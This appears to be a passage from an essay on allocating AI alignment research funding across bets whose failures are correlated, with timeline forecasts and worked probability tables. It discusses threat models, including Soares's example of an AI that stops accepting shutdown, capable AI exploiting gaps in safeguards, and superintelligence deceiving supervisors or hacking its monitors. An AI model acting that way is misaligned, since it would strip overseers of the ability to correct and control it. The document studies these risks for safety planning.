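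*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI rapidly improving itself will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power could keep finding better ways to use it, so that years of progress happen in months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that they could.

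Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted their discussion, holds a view between theirs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

The disagreement is not very large for a bet that could be ready by the end of 2028. It has about an 80% chance of being in time on Erdil's figure and somewhat less than 50% on Kokotajlo's, so a funder could reasonably back it on either view. For a bet that needs until 2036, Erdil's median suggests better than even odds, but on Kokotajlo's view it will most likely be too late. Funders of slow research therefore need to take a position on timelines, which funders of two-year projects can largely avoid.

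Funding both fast and slow bets diversifies less against short timelines than it might seem to. If a fast bet takes two years and a slow one takes ten, any future with enough time for the slow bet also has enough for the fast one. The slow bet therefore needs some other advantage, such as a better chance of success or a different way of failing.

AI may also speed up the research. If it can cut a ten-year project to two years, the number of years before the deadline is a poor guide to how much good work people and AI can do in that time. AI helps most with work that a computer can check. Recruiting companies to use a gatekeeper or settling what people want from AI may take as long as before.

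### Whether most plans miss the same hard part

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that almost all the approaches of the time failed to address the same problem, because they either assumed it away or worked on something else. The problem is that, in his view, an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects that at some point an AI will become able to master fields far outside its training, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn".

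His example is an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue goals described in English, let an operator remove them from a game, leave most of the scenery alone in Minecraft, and give good answers to moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes much more capable. It still reasons accurately, because the same methods of reasoning work everywhere. But it no longer accepts shutdown, because a system that wants almost anything can get more of it by staying on.

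*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who explains the difference by arguing that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. Rockets designed using a false theory of physics crash, but a system with the wrong goal can pursue it successfully without getting any sign that something is wrong.

Soares thinks that nearly all alignment bets depend on a shared condition that is unlikely to hold. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques one by one and reached a somewhat similar result, finding six of them prone to bad generalisation. This gives Soares only limited support, because the literature they worked from already included concerns like his.

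#### Replies to Soares

Byrnes compares Soares's argument with two replies. Quintin Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on enormous amounts of knowledge. Language models already absorb human knowledge in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect another such jump.

Beren Millidge argues that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If developers can teach an AI preferences at all, they can teach it preferences about things that nobody can do yet.

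Byrnes thinks the disagreement partly depends on how much people supervise the AI. If they check every step, they can give it feedback on each new possibility as it arises. He worries about AI that generates ideas, judges them itself, and builds on the good ones without end, as human science has done. Such an AI would keep changing its own situation, and its developers would have to predict how it would behave when it had options they never considered. He is mostly pessimistic, even though he doesn't think evolution is a close comparison for training AI.

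Byrnes has the stronger argument because it shows which facts would settle the dispute. Millidge's reply works if developers have already given the AI robust preferences, which Soares doubts. Pope's reply was stronger when AI mainly absorbed what people already knew. AI has since made its own discoveries in mathematics, but mostly in areas where a computer can check the result, so they are weaker evidence of whether AI can judge its own ideas elsewhere.

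Soares's claim is hard to test in advance. He doesn't see models' good answers to moral questions as good news, and he concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He lists a real understanding of how intelligence works as one thing that could change his mind. A funder who can't wait for that could give his claim some probability, perhaps 30% or 60%, and ask which bets could still succeed if he is right.

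The moonshots described earlier at least try to address the gap. Byrnes works on what goals an AI will have as it keeps learning, and singular learning theorists work on which of several solutions a network will learn. A gatekeeper is meant to be safe even if the AI's goals are bad. None of them is certain to work in Soares's case, and Soares calls it silly to seek provable guarantees about such systems. He also thinks people worry too much about where to aim a powerful AI, compared with how to aim it at all. If he is right, the last column of the table matters less than it seems, at least for an AI with one limited task.

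### Irving's two worlds

*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes two extreme possibilities, which Irving calls Adversaria and Basinland. In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable AI finds and exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so one weak point can be fatal. A partial solution is dangerous because it makes people feel safe.

In Basinland, alignment is more like navigation. Training has "basins", regions of behaviour that a system tends to settle into, and some are good. If developers get a system close enough to a good basin, automated methods and other AIs can bring it the rest of the way. Developers can make some mistakes, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one, but they still need to monitor their systems.

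Soares in effect argues that alignment has no such basins. He thinks many kinds of training pull a system towards reasoning well, but nothing pulls it equally strongly towards wanting what people want. Irving says nobody knows whether such basins exist, and that the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy AI.

Layered defences are much more useful in Basinland than in Adversaria, where the AI itself looks for a path through all the layers. Its search may find weaknesses that coincide, even if they would rarely do so by accident. A calculation that assumes independent failures would then be badly wrong, even if the techniques had little in common.

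#### Do theory and mainstream work fail in opposite conditions?

If mainstream work fails mainly in Adversaria, a bet that does best there is worth more than you would judge from its average chance of success. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and that mainstream work has a 70% chance of success in Basinland and 5% in Adversaria. Bet T has a 10% chance in Adversaria and 2% in Basinland, while bet B has a 2% chance in Adversaria and 10% in Basinland. Both bets average 6%. We assume that within each world, each bet's success is independent of whether mainstream work succeeds.

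| | Added in Basinland | Added in Adversaria | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet T | 0.6 points | 9.5 points | **5.1 points** |
| Bet B | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |

Bet T adds twice as much because it succeeds mostly where mainstream work has failed.

Guaranteed safe AI looks like bet T, because a proof covers every case the model allows, including those a hostile AI would choose. Theoretical work on debate could also qualify, since some results show that, under idealised assumptions, honest arguments can win even against a much stronger opponent. Singular learning theory looks more like bet B. Developers could use it to find good basins and steer training towards them, but this helps less if no good basins exist. "Theory" is therefore too broad a category for judging what complements mainstream work.

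A theoretical bet and mainstream work could also fail separately for ordinary reasons. A theory may be too simple for real networks, too slow to develop or too expensive for companies to use, whereas companies already use mainstream methods on real models. Mainstream methods may stop working once people can't judge what an AI produces, while a good theory might not need people to judge each output.

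But both could fail if AI improves very suddenly. Four of Dung and Mai's techniques, including the three cheap ones, are prone to failure after a capability jump, and a sudden jump would also leave theorists without time to finish. Irving writes that Adversaria would require more time, a far deeper understanding of intelligence and more restricted deployment. If half of all futures leave too little time for bet T, its contribution falls from 5.1 points to 2.5, and it is no better than a quick bet of type B. Bet T has an advantage only if alignment is adversarial and AI progress is slow enough, either on its own or because governments and companies slow it down.

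Like guaranteed safe AI, other theoretical bets that rely on AI for their research may need mainstream methods to work for a few more years. T is a better complement if mainstream methods work for AI that can do useful research and fail only later. Christiano expects something like this from two mainstream methods, preventing models from cheating on tasks and building better automated graders. He thinks they will help for the next few generations of models.

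## Choosing and funding bets once shared failures are counted

Suppose the funder whose ten bets all need AI companies to accept a slower product can afford one more researcher. An eleventh bet of the same kind would add only 0.3 percentage points to the 18.9% chance of at least one success. A bet that didn't need the companies' cooperation would add 1.6 points, even with just a 2% chance of success.

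The funder could instead move one of the ten researchers to work on getting the companies to cooperate, perhaps by making the safe product faster or by helping to draft rules that bind every company. If this raised the chance of cooperation from 20% to 25%, the chance that at least one of the nine remaining bets succeeds would be 23.1%, a gain of 4.2 percentage points.

The table compares these results with a case where companies are more likely to cooperate but the research is harder. Each of the ten bets has a 5% chance overall in both columns, and the entries are percentage points gained.

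| Use of one person | 20% chance of cooperation, then 25% per bet | 50% chance of cooperation, then 10% per bet |
|---|---|---|
| New person on an eleventh bet of the same kind | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| New person on a 2% bet that doesn't need cooperation | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One of the ten raises the chance of cooperation by 5 points | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| New person raises the chance of cooperation by 5 points | 4.7 | 3.3 |

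In the right-hand column, the eleventh bet is better than the outside bet. Even if the companies cooperate, there is a 35% chance that all ten bets fail, so another attempt is worth funding. In the left-hand column that chance is only 6%. The funder therefore needs to know whether the bets are more likely to fail because of the shared condition or because the research is hard.

### How far one person can move a shared condition

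The bottom two rows assume that one person can raise the chance of cooperation by five percentage points. At that rate, sixteen people would take it from 20% to 100%. The first person might achieve more than the sixteenth, but five points would still be a remarkable result.

A smaller effect could be enough. In the left-hand column, taking a researcher off a bet loses about 0.4 points, so the move is worthwhile if it raises the chance of cooperation above 20.4%. A new person would have to raise it by 1.7 points to do as well as they would on the outside bet.

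Bets can also share the need for enough time, and forecasters have estimated how much a single company can add. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, discusses Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks while continuing other research. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

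Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive on any day in a five-year period, and a bet will be ready at some point during it. Each day that the AI is delayed then raises the chance that the bet is ready in time by about 0.05 percentage points, so a three-day delay would add less than 0.2 points. If time were the shared condition in the example, that gain would be too small to justify moving a researcher, and it took a leading AI company to achieve the three-day delay.

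A law could do much more. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. On generous assumptions about when the rule starts and what it covers, Lifland expects it to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. That would be worth six to eight points in the same calculation. Someone who raised the chance of such a law by ten percentage points would therefore add 0.6 to 0.8 points to the shared condition, which is better than working on an eleventh bet but worse than working on the outside bet.

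### Whether research bets are like investments

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, have debated how much uncorrelated bets are worth. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the movement's main online forum, uses an example from investing. Suppose that each year Tesla shares have a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, while Google shares are equally likely to double or stay the same. Tesla would return an average of 9.5 times the stake each year, and Google 1.5 times. But someone who put everything into Tesla every year would have only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century. Keeping even a small part of the money in Google each year would prevent them from losing everything. The post concludes that the movement should give more weight to how uncorrelated its bets are.

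One commenter objected that altruistic bets mostly don't compound. Investors can reinvest their winnings, but a successful charity usually improves lives rather than increasing the budget for the next bet. Another replied that people and reputation do compound, since a movement with good people and a good name attracts more of both. A third pointed out that a project without funding may close before anyone learns it was the better one. This could easily happen to a small moonshot team, which would be hard to rebuild once its members had found other jobs.

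The case for bets with different conditions doesn't depend on aversion to risk. Investors accept lower average returns in exchange for less risk, but a funder who wants alignment solved should simply maximise the chance of solving it. In the original example, the eleventh bet adds 0.05 successes on average and the outside bet adds 0.02. If two solutions were worth twice as much as one, the funder should choose the eleventh bet. If one solution is enough, the outside bet is worth nearly six times as much as the eleventh, even to a funder who doesn't mind risk.

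This doesn't mean individuals should divide their own time or money. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes that if everyone gives to the charity they think best, it may receive more than it can use well. Donors can avoid this by coordinating, while each still gives to a single charity. Similarly, Ada can work full-time on one bet while the field supports many.

### A procedure for researchers

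An expert can start by listing what must hold for a bet to succeed, as Ada did for F. Dung and Mai separate general failure modes, which can affect very different techniques, from those specific to a narrow family. For example, debate fails if people are as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths, but this would not affect a gatekeeper. Ada needs every condition on her list to judge how promising F is, but only the general failure modes could make F and unrelated bets fail together.

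Cryptographers do something similar when they prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, wants to bring this approach to AI safety. It plans to work out what is impossible under explicit assumptions as well as what is achievable. Ada's list will still contain only conditions she has thought of, so she should show it to someone who expects F to fail and ask what is missing.

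Ada should then find out which of these conditions other bets already depend on. In the original ten-bet example, each existing bet multiplies the value of the next by 0.75, the chance that a bet fails even when the companies cooperate, so the first bet adds 5 points and the third only 2.8. Ada can use the reduced figure as F's promise in the break-even rule. The comparison takes time, so she can skip it if only one or two other bets share F's conditions.

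Within her own field, Ada should prefer a version of the bet that needs fewer of the crowded conditions. For example, she could use formal methods to make ordinary software secure instead of building a gatekeeper. If this has a 28% chance of success, seven times F's 4%, it is the better choice as long as its success would be worth more than a seventh as much as F's. But if she keeps removing difficult conditions, she may end up with a project that will probably succeed but hardly matters, which is the streetlight problem again. She could guard against this by writing down what success would be worth before estimating how likely it is.

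If another field looks better, Ada should find a collaborator there before she moves. A neuroscientist could tell her early on whether her ideas for N make sense, and could vouch for her, as recommenders in the new field seemed to do for PhD applicants. But teaching her would take time from the collaborator's own research, and the collaborator would probably rate N more highly than an outsider would.

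Paid programmes can cover some of the cost of a trial. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists residencies and fellowships for people outside the usual routes into AI research. Several are for career changers, and most don't require a PhD or machine learning publications. Many of the winter programmes had closed by October, so applicants may need to plan several months ahead. Someone like Ada, who wants to switch alignment bets, may find it easier to arrange a trial directly with the other team.

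Ada should also decide in advance what would make her stop working on F, because after three years she will find it easy to justify continuing. On her first estimates, she adds 0.5 points on N, and 0.6 on F if the gatekeeper has a 15% chance of adoption, so she should leave F if that chance falls below 12.5%. On her later estimate of 0.1 points for N, she should stay until the chance falls below 2.5%.

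*Playing in the dark*, another forum post, gives a reason to distrust such rules. It compares shaping the future to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered. It takes roughly a hundred thousand hands to distinguish that edge from luck, but humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once. The post concludes that researchers cannot tell from interim results when to change direction or what to change to. It praises venture capital funds for committing their money for a decade.

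This is a good argument against stopping just because the work seems to be going badly. Three years without a breakthrough is almost no evidence against a bet with a 5% chance of success, since a good long shot would usually look the same. But some of the conditions a bet depends on can fail visibly, as ARIA found when an international agreement began to look less likely. If every leading AI company ruled out using a gatekeeper, Ada could see that F had become a worse bet without a long record of results. A ten-year commitment also makes less sense for someone who expects dangerous AI within three years.

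### A procedure for funders

A funder can see many bets at once and should sort them by the conditions they depend on, instead of by discipline. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) similarly recommended judging research partly by whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI. Krakovna thought MIRI's controversial work was valuable because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

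Some shared conditions are hard to notice. In the comments on *Uncorrelated Bets*, someone from the charity adviser Founders Pledge explained that its climate fund supports approaches that matter most when others fail. For example, it backs both emissions cuts and carbon removal. The post's writer replied that the whole fund still aimed for net-zero emissions, and asked about helping people adapt to a hotter climate, perhaps with cheap air conditioning. The writer had found this gap by asking what belief all the investments shared. A funder of alignment research who asked the same question might notice that every grant depends on someone recognising a correct solution.

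The funder can then look for gaps. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts research agendas by the problems they would help with if they succeeded, using a list Dalrymple drew up in 2023. The table shows seven of the list's thirteen problems. An agenda can count towards more than one problem.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
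| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Plans that would solve alignment may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

A low number is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that a problem needs money. The review leaves out policy and strategy, according to its *Methodology*, and this probably explains why so few agendas deal with someone else deploying unsafe AI. Its team also made best guesses about which problems each of the roughly 70 agendas would help with. They counted agendas, so a problem with three could have more people working on it than a problem with thirteen. People may also have avoided a problem because nobody knows how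 to make progress on it. A funder could pay someone to spend a few months finding out.

The row on humanlike minds looks like a better lead because it matches Byrnes's biggest worry about copying human social instincts. Dung and Mai would often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the other techniques. By the same reasoning, a funder may do well to choose a fairly weak proposal on a neglected problem over a stronger one on a crowded problem.

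Krakovna mentions filtering proposals for quality and then choosing by lottery among those that pass. This would reduce the influence of the funder's tastes. But a single draw would roughly reproduce the mix of applicants, so a funder who wants to fill gaps should hold a separate draw for each group of conditions.

Some gaps will need people from other fields, and the funder should help pay for the move. When Ada left F to Dev and took N, they together added 1.0 points instead of 0.85, but she was the one who had to retrain. A grant could cover her first two or three years, her collaborator's time and the computing she needs. Some of this money would go to people who would have moved anyway, and some to people who turn out to be bad at the new work. A paid trial would identify many of those who are bad at it before the funder committed to a larger grant.

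Funders should also consider spending money on the shared condition itself, which is that developers cooperate. Dung and Mai think political action is central to making developers more willing and able to pay a safety tax, and RESI recognises that its technical work will also require influence over policy, regulation and enforcement. But a complexity theorist has no obvious advantage in persuading legislators, so it may be better to hire someone who does and keep all ten researchers on their bets. Researchers have more to offer if companies are refusing to adopt the safe product because it is slow, since they may be able to make it faster. The main argument against this spending is that its effects are very hard to measure, so a funder could spend years on it without learning whether cooperation had become more likely.

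### Obstacles to coordination

Nobody knows how strongly most alignment bets depend on each other, but rough estimates may be good enough. Suppose each of the ten bets has a 10% chance of success if the companies cooperate and a 3.75% chance if they refuse. With a 20% chance of cooperation, each bet's overall chance is still 5%. The chance of at least one success is 38.4%, almost as high as the 40.1% for independent bets. It was only 18.9% in the original example because none of the bets could succeed without cooperation. A funder can therefore ask how likely each bet is to succeed if the companies refuse, and worry mainly about those with almost no chance. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate, so the funder should also ask someone who isn't applying.

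A funder who makes every decision is also a source of correlated failure, since one mistaken belief about AI could affect all the grants. Dividing the budget among several people who choose separately might help. A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* gave the example of the Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, which let many outside grantmakers choose projects, partly to avoid overly correlated bets. But Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Although many people had chosen the grants, all the money came from one source. Another commenter on the post had complained that too much of the movement's funding came from technology and cryptocurrency.

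Researchers who choose separately may all pick the same neglected problem. *Shallow Review* covers work only up to November 2025, so several people may since have read that a problem has no research agendas and started on it without knowing about each other. A funder could keep a current list of who plans to start on which problem, though some researchers would rather not reveal their plans to competitors.

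Researchers also tend to be rewarded for continuing their current line of research. A researcher who spends a year persuading companies to use a gatekeeper may have no papers to show for it, and one who abandons a bet may have even less to show. Funders could pay people to write up why a bet failed. Impossibility results of the kind RESI wants are especially useful, because the researcher gets a publication and other people learn what not to try.

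People usually work better on something they believe in. Ada would add 0.5 points by moving to N, compared with 0.35 by joining Dev on F. If she thought N was hopeless and was less than 70% as effective there as the estimate assumes, she would add more on F. Funders should therefore offer people good reasons and conditions for joining a neglected bet, and accept that some will refuse. If nobody qualified believes in a bet enough to spend several years on it, that is some evidence against the bet, though not much if only a few people are trained to judge it.
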